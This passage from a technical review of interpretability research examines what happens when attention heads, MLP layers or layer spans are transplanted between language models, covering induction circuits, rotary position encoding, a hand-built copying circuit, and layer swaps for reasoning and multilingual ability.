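| AND (both needed) | Recovers nothing | Loses everything |
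| OR (either is enough) | Recovers everything | Loses nothing |
| ADDER (contributions sum) | Recovers its own share | Loses its own share |

Layer 0 behaves much like one input to an AND gate, because transplanting it alone recovers only 14% but re-drawing it alone loses 70%. For the previous-token heads, transplanting recovers 31% and re-drawing loses only 13%. Transplanting one group at a time would therefore rank the previous-token heads first, the induction heads second and layer 0 last, while re-drawing one group at a time reverses that order. The Mamba experiment with 48 recipients tested whether each layer was sufficient on its own, so it could have missed a layer that matters mainly in combination with others.

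The analogy with gates isn't exact, because activation patching doesn't change the weights. When experimenters restore a late component's activation, that activation already contains the results of all the correct processing before it. Transplanting a head copies only its weights, so its output still depends on what the recipient's earlier layers compute. This makes late components look less useful in a transplant than in a patching experiment.

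The second difference is that the models train afterwards, so the scores partly measure how easily training can supply a missing part. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in two-layer Transformers that had only attention. Learning the circuit required three abilities: carrying the previous token forward, matching it with the current token, and copying the answer to the output. They illustrate the interaction with a product of three quantities. In its simplest form, the loss is

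L = ½(1 − abc)²

and the training signal for a is bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the signal for a is about 0.01. Setting c to its final value of 1 raises it to about 0.1, and setting both b and c to 1 raises it to 0.9. A missing part is therefore hard to learn while the others are also missing, and much easier once they are in place.

Their experiments with real networks were consistent with this. The sharp fall in loss normally took about 200,000 training steps, but it took only about 75,000 when they supplied the first layer's finished output throughout training. Supplying only the attention pattern of a previous-token head made little difference to the shape of the loss curve, because the head still had to learn what to copy.

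This may explain why layer 0 and the previous-token heads recovered 64% without any induction heads, since the recipient only had to learn the last stage of the circuit. It may also explain why re-drawing the previous-token heads did so little harm, because the donor still had what it needed to form new ones. Singh and colleagues also found redundancy in a trained network. Its strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy on the task alone, and the remaining heads did equally well without it.

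### Rotary position encoding

How these models represent position helps explain what layer 0 contributes. A plain dot product between a query and a key has the same value however far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which models such as Llama 3 and Gemma use, makes the result depend on distance. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product depends on the angle between two arrows, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens.

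In Fittschen and colleagues' models, each head has 32 pairs. Pair p turns by

θ_p = 10000^(−2(p−1)/64) radians per position.

The first pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) at every token, and the eighth by 0.13 radians. The 21st turns by 0.003 radians per token, which adds up to about 18 degrees over 100 tokens, and the last turns by less than one degree over the same distance. Fittschen and colleagues call the first eight pairs fast and the last twelve slow. Fast pairs can distinguish the previous token from the one before it, while slow pairs are better suited to comparing content because they behave almost like an ordinary dot product over short distances.

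In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that a head with no position encoding can't reliably attend to the previous token. If the same token occurs twice, both occurrences can have identical keys, so the head can't attend more to the nearer one. With RoPE, a head can attend to the previous token as sharply as required, up to any fixed length of text. In the pretrained model Gemma 7B, they found a previous-token head that relied on the fast pairs. Most heads put more weight on the slow pairs, which they think carry meaning.

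### The constant vector from layer 0

A previous-token head has to attend to the previous position whatever the tokens are. If its queries and keys varied much from token to token, the content could shift its attention to other positions. The head therefore needs an input that is the same at every position, which layer 0's MLP provides in the donor.

Three heads in layer 0 attend mostly to the current token. Together they write a copy of the token's embedding about 32 times as large as the original, and this copy makes up 97% of the MLP's input. One part of the MLP's output varies with the token, and another part is the same vector at every position. Fittschen and colleagues tested the role of this constant vector by changing the donor's layer 0 and measuring the effects on one previous-token head, one induction head and the copying loss.

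| Change to the donor | Previous-token score | Induction score | Copy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The average keeps the constant vector and removes everything that varies between tokens. The previous-token head works perfectly with only the constant vector. The induction head also works, and the change raises copy loss by only about 30% of the difference between the intact donor and one with no MLP output. Removing the attention output leaves the previous-token head intact but ruins copying, because it removes the copy of the current token's identity.

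Even the intact donor isn't good at copying random tokens. If its copy loss of 6.2 is in nats, the usual unit, that corresponds to a probability of about 0.2% for the right token, about 30 times what uniform guessing over the 16,000-token vocabulary would give. A head can attend to the right place much of the time even when the model would fail almost every string-level test.

The constant comes from many neurons at once. The MLP in these models has a gate, and computes

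MLP(x) = Σ SiLU(gₙ·x)(uₙ·x) dₙ

where neuron n compares the input x with two directions, g and u, and writes its result along a third, d. SiLU(z) equals z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If g and u are the same, the product of the two factors is z²/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is never negative. If they are opposite, the product is never positive. Such a neuron has a non-zero average even when its inputs are positive and negative equally often.

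In the donor, g and u are only partly aligned, and neurons with positive and negative averages are equally common. Their outputs mostly add up instead of cancelling, because each neuron's output direction has a positive or negative component along one shared direction, in proportion to the alignment of g and u. A negative average multiplied by a negative component gives a positive contribution, so both kinds of neuron add to the same vector. Of the 2,688 neurons, 2,080 contribute in the same direction, and the others cancel only about 2% of the total.

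This mechanism probably helps the constant persist without the donor's embeddings, because it depends on the typical size of the input along certain directions rather than on any particular token's vector. Donors trained on German, Turkish and part-of-speech tags have the same pattern in their weights.

Larger models get a constant in other ways. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed distance back in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In these heads, the queries, the keys or both were nearly the same for every token before rotation, and the attention pattern persisted on random tokens. For first-layer heads, they traced this in Gemma and Llama to the token embeddings, which all share a large common component, and in Qwen to large bias terms (fixed numbers the layer adds to each query and key).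 A transplant from Gemma or Llama that replaced the embeddings with random ones could therefore break these first-layer heads, even if it kept all their weights.

### Looking one place back

With constant queries and keys, the attention score before the softmax depends only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

ℓ(Δ) = Σ A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

Here A_p is the strength of pair p, and φ_p is the angle between the query and key arrows before rotation. If φ_p equals θ_p, each term becomes A_p cos(θ_p(Δ − 1)), which is largest at Δ = 1, the previous token. The terms for fast-rotating pairs fall most quickly as Δ moves away from 1.

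The fast pairs in the donor's previous-token heads match this plan. When Fittschen and colleagues removed those pairs from one head, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.08. Removing the slow pairs instead reduced it to 0.75, so they also contribute. The slow pairs turn so little over short distances that they add nearly the same negative amount to every attention score.

The slow pairs affect the softmax because the constant vector is stronger at some positions than at others. Adding the same number to every score would have no effect. Suppose each of the eight fast pairs has a strength of 1, and the slow pairs subtract the fast pairs' total at distance 2.

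| Distance back | Fast pairs only | Fast and slow pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.35 | −2.58 |

If the key two places back is 30% stronger than the others, the fast pairs alone give it a score of 9.0, and the head attends to the wrong token. With the slow pairs included, its score is zero regardless of the extra 30%, so the head attends to the previous token.

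Cheng and colleagues found that in the larger models, medium and fast pairs contributed most to such heads and slow pairs contributed little. The cancelling role may therefore be particular to the small donor. Earlier evidence does support the idea that a previous-token head needs only position. In a replication note published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that replacing such a head's attention in a two-layer model with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss.

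### Matching the current token

An induction head must match tokens by content, regardless of the distance between them. In the donor's four induction heads, 84% to 88% of the query and key strength (measured by squared size) is in the slow pairs, and only 2% to 3% is in the fast ones. In the induction head tested above, most of the key comes from the two previous-token heads. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both, the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. Its query comes mainly from layer 0, through the MLP and one of the heads that copy the current token.

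This reliance on slow pairs seems to extend to other models. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much rotation can change a head's comparison of queries and keys:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, R(Δ) is the rotation for distance Δ, I is the identity matrix, and the distances are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. A head that relies on slow pairs has a low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, heads with lower ρ tended to have higher induction scores (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads were always among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. Researchers can compute ρ without running the model, but a low ρ alone doesn't identify an induction head, because other heads that match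 content also have low values.

Distance limits how well slow pairs can match a query to an identical key. The 21st pair makes a quarter turn after about 500 tokens and then no longer helps with the match. The slowest pairs stay useful much longer, but Barbero and colleagues proved for a single pair that no rotating comparison can stay reliable at every distance. Fittschen and colleagues tested repeated strings only 128 tokens long, so their induction scores are weak evidence about copying across thousands of tokens.

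Real induction heads also do more than match one exact token. Scherlis replaced one head's attention with a simple rule of attending to the first token of the text and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added about 10 percentage points.

### A circuit built by hand

If the circuit's function is enough to produce the benefit, a circuit that works the same way should help even if none of its weights come from training. Fittschen and colleagues built one into a random model. As with mimetic initialisation of Mamba, they wrote a pattern from pretrained weights into random ones, but this pattern was a complete circuit across several layers:

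1. Three heads in layer 0 match each token with itself and write its identity into a fixed set of directions in the residual stream.
2. Layer 0's MLP writes a constant vector, through the same partial alignment of g and u.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to look one place back, and write that token's identity into a second set of directions.
4. Four induction heads compare the current token with these stored previous tokens on the slow pairs, then write the token they find into a third set of directions.

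The heads occupy the same positions as in the donor, and several settings, such as how strongly g and u align, come from measurements of the donor. The construction keeps the overall size of the random weights, so larger weights can't explain the result. Before training, the previous-token heads scored 0.97 and 0.99, and the induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81.

After 30 million words of training, the perplexities were:

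| Starting weights | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Hand-built circuit | 70.5 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 70.5 |
| Full donor | 71.6 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The hand-built circuit recovers (88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9) = 17.9 / 17.5, or 102%, of the full donor's gain. For individual seeds, the share ranges from 98% to 105%, so the two are effectively tied.

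The hand-built circuit contains no vocabulary, grammar or facts, yet it helps as much as layers trained on 100 million words of English. At this budget, the benefit therefore doesn't require stored knowledge of English. The donor's layers may contain such knowledge, but if so, it gave no measurable advantage over the circuit alone.

The hand-built circuit also did better than the transplanted donor circuit, which recovered 79%. Trained heads may depend on signals from parts of the donor that were not transplanted, whereas the hand-built parts were designed to work together. Nobody has tested this explanation.

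After the same 30 million words, the German and Turkish donors reached average perplexities of about 78 at best, well behind the hand-built circuit's 70.5. If a copying circuit alone can do that well, those donors must have weaker circuits or contain something that slows down the learning of English. Transplanting only the German donor's circuit could help show which explanation is right.

Fittschen and colleagues also tuned the baseline's learning rate but didn't vary its starting scale. Stern and colleagues had closed a similar gap by starting the token embeddings at a smaller scale. Better random weights might let the baseline form its own circuit sooner, which would shrink the gain from both the donor and the hand-built circuit.

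### How the advantage fades

How much the circuit helps depends heavily on how long the recipient trains. The table shows average perplexity for separate runs of each length, using donors trained on 100 million words. Each length has its own tokenizer, so perplexities can be compared only within a row.

| Further training (words) | Baseline | English donor | Reduction | Shuffle-Dyck donor | Reduction |
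|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1573.5 | 1296.3 | 18% | 1494.9 | 5% |
| 3 million | 656.2 | 441.9 | 33% | 688.1 | −5% |
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 | 45% | 242.6 | 3% |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 | 21% | 82.9 | 8% |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 | 3% | 44.9 | 4% |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 | 1% | 32.2 | 3% |

The English donor's advantage peaks at 45% after 10 million words and falls to about 1% after 300 million, which is within the variation between seeds. By then the baseline has long had its own induction heads, so the circuit gives the recipient an early start on an ability it would soon learn through ordinary training.

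At 300 million words, the Shuffle-Dyck donor does better than the English one in all three seeds, although it began without induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues ran this donor at every length but did not investigate what it transfers, and the ranking at 300 million words is based on this one donor.

The circuit's fading advantage could explain a puzzling result from Hu and colleagues. Besides brackets, they tried an artificial language in which every string is a sequence followed by its copy. It didn't improve the loss on natural text at any length of first-stage training they tried, even though it seems the obvious way to teach copying. They measured that loss after about 665 million tokens, when a head start from induction heads would probably have disappeared. But fading alone can't explain why the copying language made the final loss slightly worse.

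Fittschen and colleagues tested the transplants and the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words. At 10 million words, the English donor was further ahead of the German and Turkish ones, so knowledge of English might account for more of its gain. At 300 million, the donor's whole gain was about 0.3 points of perplexity, less than the variation between seeds, so dividing it among layers and heads would be meaningless.

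## Transplants between related models without retraining

In all the transplants described so far, researchers trained the recipient after copying the weights, so its score depended on both the copied weights and the later training. If the donor and recipient descend from the same pretrained model, researchers can often test the recipient without training it further.

Without retraining, any change in the recipient's answers must come from the copied weights working with the recipient's existing ones. The recipient can't learn the ability by itself, and the result doesn't depend on a training budget. But this test can't measure how much a layer would help a new model learn, and a failure may only mean that the recipient doesn't supply the input the layer needs.

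### Why a shared ancestor matters

The residual stream has no fixed coordinate system. Take a trained Transformer and rotate every vector in the stream, so that h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation matrix. If every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and every matrix that writes to it becomes RW, the rotated model gives exactly the same outputs, because

W Rᵀ R h = W h

(Some kinds of normalisation require small changes to the neighbouring matrices first.) But a layer moved from the rotated model into the original would compute WRᵀh. If the rotation is random and the vectors have 768 entries, the direction this layer reads and the direction that carries the information would typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.04, so the layer would pick up almost none of its signal.

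Two models that start from different random weights generally end up with different directions, even with the same architecture and training data. The same function also tends to end up in different places. Fittschen and colleagues' three runs from random weights had no induction-head position in common. So matching matrix shapes are not enough for a transplant to work.

Fine-tuning mostly preserves the directions already present in a model. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models. In the 32-billion-weight model, fine-tuning moved the average token vector by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 near the output. A middle layer copied from one version into the other should therefore receive nearly its usual input, but a late layer may not.

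### A finished attention head in an early checkpoint

Donor and recipient can even be the same model at two points in its training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used saved checkpoints of Pythia and a task close to copying. After "When Ada and Ben went to the market, Ben gave a book to", the next word should be "Ada". They scored each model by

LD = logit of the name mentioned once − logit of the name mentioned twice

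so a positive value means that the model prefers the right name.

Pythia gets worse at this during training before it gets better. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million weights gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on only 32% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text is still falling. Several heads already copy the repeated name to the output, and blocking them shifts the logits toward the right name. The finished model also has a head that lowers the repeated name's logit. From the last position, this head gives 93% of its attention to the name's second mention, compared with less than 1% at step 2,000.

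Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the early checkpoint. These are about 200,000 of the model's 160 million weights, and everything else stayed as it was. The mean LD rose from −0.753 to +0.849, compared with +3.790 in the finished model. With the early checkpoint as the baseline, the share of the gap closed is

(0.849 − (−0.753)) / (3.790 − (−0.753)) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 35%

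The early checkpoint typically makes the wrong name about twice as likely as the right one. With the new head, the right name is about 2.3 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 44 times in the finished model. The transplant raises accuracy from 32% to 69%, which closes more than half of the accuracy gap, since the finished model can't score above 100%.

The table gives the results for three model sizes. The column for eight other heads shows how much of the gap a control transplant closed. The last column shows how much of the gap reopened when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output in the finished model with its average.

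| Weights | Early LD | With finished head | Finished LD | Gap closed | Eight other heads | Reopened by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35% | −5% | 59% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 68% | 11% | 46% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 41% | 6% | 42% |

The control moved eight times as many heads as the main test and had far less effect, which shows that finished weights don't help just by being finished. The control is imperfectly matched, however, because Dahiya and Blondin drew the eight heads at random only after excluding the suppressing head and the twenty heads that do most to promote the right name. Drawing a single head at random many times would match the main test more closely and would also show how much the result varies.

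Multiplying the early head's output by 16 moved the 160-million-weight model only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the finished one. This is also evidence against weight size as the explanation, which is a concern for retrained transplants too.

In the model with 160 million weights, removing the head hurts performance more than transplanting it helps, so the head probably relies on parts that the early checkpoint lacks. In the 410-million model, transplanting has the larger effect. The removal figures may be somewhat too high, because Dahiya and Blondin chose each head for the damage its removal caused. In the 410-million model, they also added the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name, which raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

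The suppressing head depends on information about which name is repeated, and earlier layers help supply this information. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the finished model's first MLP with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. In the smallest model, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this effect reached the head directly, so it must have passed through the layers in between. A transplanted head can work immediately only if the early checkpoint already provides enough of this signal.

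The score measures only the model's preference between two names. At step 2,000, the smallest model's top guess was neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs also each developed a suppressing head, but it was head 10 of layer 10 in one and head 7 of the same layer in the other. Copying head 10 from the first model into the second would therefore replace a head that has a different function. Any mismatch between the directions the two models use would be a further problem.

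### Copying weights and pasting activations

A transplanted component computes its output from the recipient's own token vectors, while activation patching pastes in an output already computed by the donor. The two methods can therefore trace the same ability to different components. Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned to produce a useful signal in layer 3, and a head in layer 9 strengthens that signal using weights that fine-tuning didn't change. Pasting the head's output into the pretrained model adds the signal, so the head looks crucial. Copying the head's weights changes nothing, because the pretrained model already has them, and the signal appears only if layer 3 is copied.

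*Weight Patching* (2026) uses this difference to look for the weights where fine-tuning stored the ability to follow instructions. It copies selected weights from a specialised model into its base model, keeps the input the same, and measures whether an internal state linked to the ability recovers. Activation methods then trace where the model gathers that state and turns it into output. Testing every head or neuron separately would take a lot of compute, so the method first screens them with a gradient-based estimate.

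Dahiya and Blondin tried both methods on the suppressing head. Pasting in its output raised LD by 0.583 in the 160-million-weight model and by 0.752 in the 410-million-weight model. Pasting in another head's output of similar size raised LD by 0.013 in the smaller model and lowered it by 0.351 in the larger one. Unlike the eight-head bundle, this control compares one head with one other head, but it tests the output rather than the weights.

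Copying the weights had a much larger effect than pasting the output, raising LD by 1.602 and 2.578. This may be because the pasted output fits the finished model's internal directions, while the copied head works from the early checkpoint's own vectors. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two methods as addressing different questions and don't test this explanation.

### Reasoning layers in six sets of models

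One head can carry a good part of a narrow preference. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few layers can carry a broader ability, mathematical reasoning. They used three sizes of Ministral, two of Qwen and one of Llama, with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each of these six, there is a pretrained base model, an instruction-tuned model (the recipient) and a model trained to reason at length (the donor).

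They chose the layers by comparing the two models' activations, without looking at accuracy. They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer while the base model and the donor processed 87 mathematics problems. For each model, they measured the similarity between activations at every pair of points and reduced these similarities to a single coordinate, a method brain researchers use to map the cortex. They then selected the longest run of layers in which this coordinate differed strongly between the two models. This run covered 15% to 35% of the layers.

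Copying the whole span into the recipient raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on the same 87 problems (95% interval 0.8 to 5.6). On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult school competition with 30 problems a year, it added 4.2 and 5.1 points. However, on AIME 2024, Llama lost 1.9 points and the largest Ministral lost 0.6.

The researchers then moved a window of the same width along each model. On all three tests, average accuracy rose as the window overlapped more with the chosen span, and windows with no overlap made the recipients worse. The chosen span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, by 0.6 to 15.2 points, although ten of the 18 confidence intervals include zero. In the five models where the chosen span was not the central window, it beat the central window in 13 of 15 comparisons, so being near the middle doesn't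 fully explain its advantage.

The layers that changed most in training were not the useful ones to copy. Across layers, the size of the weight change was almost uncorrelated with the change in the coordinate (median correlation −0.014). Copying a window centred on the largest weight change did worse than copying the chosen span in all 18 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average. In the smallest Ministral, that window was the first nine layers, and copying them cut accuracy on the 87 problems from 78.9% to 66.7%, while copying the chosen span raised it to 82.8%.

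These results are evidence that a useful region exists, but not that it holds most of the donor's ability. The next table covers 413 further problems that were not used to choose the layers. Its last column shows the result of the share formula where the donor is well ahead.

| Model set | Layers copied | Recipient | With transplant | Donor | Share of donor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 9 of 26 | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% | – |
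| Ministral 8B | 7 of 34 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% | – |
| Ministral 14B | 6 of 40 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | – |
| Qwen 7B | 7 of 28 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 21% |
| Qwen 14B | 7 of 48 | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 8 of 32 | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 10% |

Transplanting a quarter of the layers transferred only 21% of the donor's lead over the recipient in Qwen 7B and 10% in Llama. In the two larger Ministral sets, the donor was worse than the recipient on these problems, so there was no lead to transfer. The figures come from a single run, and the smaller differences could be noise.

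Transplanting the span didn't transfer all of the donors' abilities, either. In five sets, the donor scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher than the recipient on trivia questions, and after the transplant the recipient's score stayed closer to its old level than to the donor's.

Copying layers recovered a larger share of the gain in a medical model. Lee, Yu and colleagues used the same method to choose six layers of UltraMedical, a specialised version of Llama, and copied them into its instruction-tuned parent. The parent's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to UltraMedical's 73.0%. When they copied the parent's six layers into UltraMedical instead, its accuracy did not fall, at 73.8%. The six layers were therefore sufficient for much of the gain but not necessary for it, so other layers must be able to provide the same skill.

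### Swapping layers between languages

A layer may also be useful to a recipient that performs better than the donor. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) fine-tuned copies of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base to write out their reasoning in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. For each language except English, they also trained a version that reads and answers in that language but reasons in English. These versions scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher than the copies that reasoned in that language, averaged over tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

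The researchers compared the weight changes from fine-tuning in each language. The changes pointed in similar directions in layers 13 to 22, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, but differed much more towards both ends of the model. The researchers therefore copied those ten layers from the English specialist into the other specialists. The table shows average accuracy in the recipient's language.

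| Language | Recipient | With English layers | Version reasoning in English | Gap closed | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% | 74.27 |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% | 73.53 |
| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | 125% | 74.41 |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% | 66.49 |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% | 37.96 |

The Swahili result is the most informative. The English specialist is very bad at Swahili, yet its middle layers improved a model that was far better at it. Those layers must contain something that works in Swahili once the surrounding layers handle the language.

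The outer layers control which language the model reasons in. The French model reasoned in French when the copied window ended by layer 22, but switched to English when it extended further. For Chinese, copying the same ten layers caused about 60% of the reasoning to switch to English, so Lasbordes and colleagues copied only layers 13 to 20.

Their best control changed only the donor. The French model scored 72.34 with layers 13 to 22 from the Chinese specialist and 72.12 with those from the German one, about the same as with no transplant. The benefit therefore depends on the donor being the English specialist, not just on using similarly trained middle layers, probably because the base model saw far more English in pretraining.

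The percentages make small differences look large, since the French gap is only 2.7 points. They also average over very different tests. On grade-school mathematics, the French model overtook the version that reasons in English, but on AIME it closed only 48% of the gap, and the Swahili model closed 22%. Each language had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another seed.

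### Swaps in OLMo 2, Phi and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, in both directions, but the effects were often too small to show which layers matter. They report that replacing middle blocks sometimes helped slightly and that replacing blocks at either end did harm. In one of the 13-billion-weight models, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even the largest of these changes amounts to about 40 answers.

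The pattern agrees with the language swaps, and Zhao and colleagues found it across several tests and model sizes. But if two models hardly differ on a test, swapping their layers can't reveal much about where the difference lies. They saw larger effects when they chose which layers to fine-tune. In the 7-billion-weight model, training additions to one fifth of the layers, near the middle, gave 37.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 28% when additions to all layers were trained. This shows where training is effective, but it doesn't show what the existing weights do.

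Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied individual weight matrices instead of whole layers. For each matrix, they compared the average size of its output in two related models during generation, then copied the 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 matrices with the largest differences. They paired Phi-3-mini with its update Phi-3.5-mini, and Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version. The recipient was whichever model in the pair did worse at a given limit on answer length.

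Their most striking figure is a "recovery" of 300%. With answers limited to 32 tokens, one Phi model scored 6%, the other 8%, and the recipient with copied matrices 12%. But the test had only 50 problems, so the scores were 3, 4 and 6 correct answers:

(6 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 300%

A limit of 32 tokens also leaves little room for solving a mathematics problem step by step.

Yoon and colleagues tried five matrix counts and report the best one, which they picked on the same 50 problems. If each count produced an independent model with a true accuracy of 6%, the best of the five would get at least six answers right about a third of the time. They also used only one seed. They report no transplant of randomly chosen matrices, or of those with the smallest differences, so even a real improvement would not show that the selection method had found the right parts.

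The Gemma result at the longest answer limit is more believable, but the transplant was spread over more of the model. With answers of up to 512 tokens, transplanting 64 matrices, about a third of those in the model's layers, raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 6% to 14%. Its instruction-tuned donor scored 30%, so the transplant closed a third of the gap.

### Checks before crediting a few layers

The most important control is to transplant the same number of layers at other positions, and the chosen layers should be compared with the best of these transplants as well as the average. Lee, Yu and colleagues did this in a seventh model, OLMo 3 7B, where they copied seven layers at a time from the fine-tuned version into the pretrained one. The untouched recipient solved 34.7 of 87 problems on average. Layers 8 to 14, which their analysis had picked out, raised this to 41.7, but three other positions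 did slightly better, and layers 22 to 28 reached 44.7. Moving that window up by two layers cut the score to 12.3. The differences among the better positions are within the noise, so many groups of seven layers seem about equally useful in this model. The six medical layers have no such comparison, so other UltraMedical layers might have transferred as much skill.

A second check is to count the problems that the recipient can no longer solve. When Lee, Yu and colleagues copied reasoning layers into UltraMedical, the window that helped most with mathematics left medical accuracy unchanged because it fixed 134 answers and broke 134 others. The span chosen by their method gained less in mathematics, but it fixed 101 medical answers and broke 86.

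Across the six main sets, recipients with the chosen span still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before the transplant, compared with 82.2% for windows elsewhere. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0% for the other windows. The models sample their answers at random, so the recipients would probably have failed some of the lost 8% on a second attempt even without a transplant. Running the untouched recipient twice would show how many.

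Longer answers could also explain the gains in reasoning, because donors of this kind write more before they answer, and the transplants made recipients write somewhat more too. To test this explanation, Lee, Yu and colleagues made five unmodified recipients write more by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too soon. On AIME 2024, this lowered Qwen 14B's score from 13.6% to 11.1% or 10.0%, depending on the target length, while the transplant raised it to 22.2%. The transplant also beat forced continuation on both AIME tests in all three Ministral models. On the 87 easier problems, however, two of the Ministral models did slightly better with forced continuation. Extra length may therefore account for some of the gains on easier problems. The test can't fully rule it out on the hard ones, since a model that has never learned to use extra space may waste it.

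Researchers should choose the layers using different data from the data they score on. Lasbordes and colleagues picked layers 13 to 22 after trying seven windows on the French tests, so the French figure of 89% is probably somewhat too high. The German, Spanish and Swahili tests are fairer because they reused the same window. Choosing layers without accuracy scores is safer, but the result can still depend on which inputs researchers use. When Lee, Yu and colleagues chose spans using AIME problems instead of the 87 easier ones, the spans beat random windows of equal width in only three of six models on AIME 2024 and one of six on AIME 2025. Anyone who tried several sets of inputs and reported the best result would still be using test scores to choose the layers.

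## Why a layer's effect is not the same as a capability

It is tempting to say that a donor layer "has" the ability to copy. For layer 31 of the Mamba donor, the argument would go like this:

1. New models filled with copies of layer 31 learn to copy unusually well.
2. Layer 31 has a long memory, correlated query and key weights, and a band in its attention map, all of which suit copying.
3. So the donor's ability to copy sits in layer 31.

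The evidence for the first two statements is fairly good, but the third doesn't follow from them because it also requires that the donor itself uses layer 31 to copy and that no other part of the donor could copy in its place. Researchers have tested similar inferences mostly in Transformers, where they can disable single attention heads.

### Gains from removing a rival

Transplanting a layer into a trained model adds the donor's weights and deletes the weights they replace, and sometimes the deletion alone helps.

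Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They set the output of each head to zero in turn, selected the ten heads whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of them. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search. In SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, removing at most three heads raised accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the same test rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. On tests of code, reading and common sense, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 5.2 points. Some of the small gains may be due to chance. For example, Qwen2.5-3B's gain of 1.4 points on the arithmetic test amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

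A simplified model shows how successful training can produce such a head. Suppose two tasks share an input U, which is either 1 or −1. Task A should ignore U, while task B should multiply it by a. If the model gives U a weight of w in both tasks, the squared errors are

error on A = w²

error on B = (a − w)²

The total error is smallest at w = a/2, which is wrong for both tasks. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights can concentrate this compromise in particular heads. Removing those heads sets w to zero, so the error on A falls from a²/4 to zero and the error on B rises from a²/4 to a². They offer this as one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains what happens in SmolLM3.

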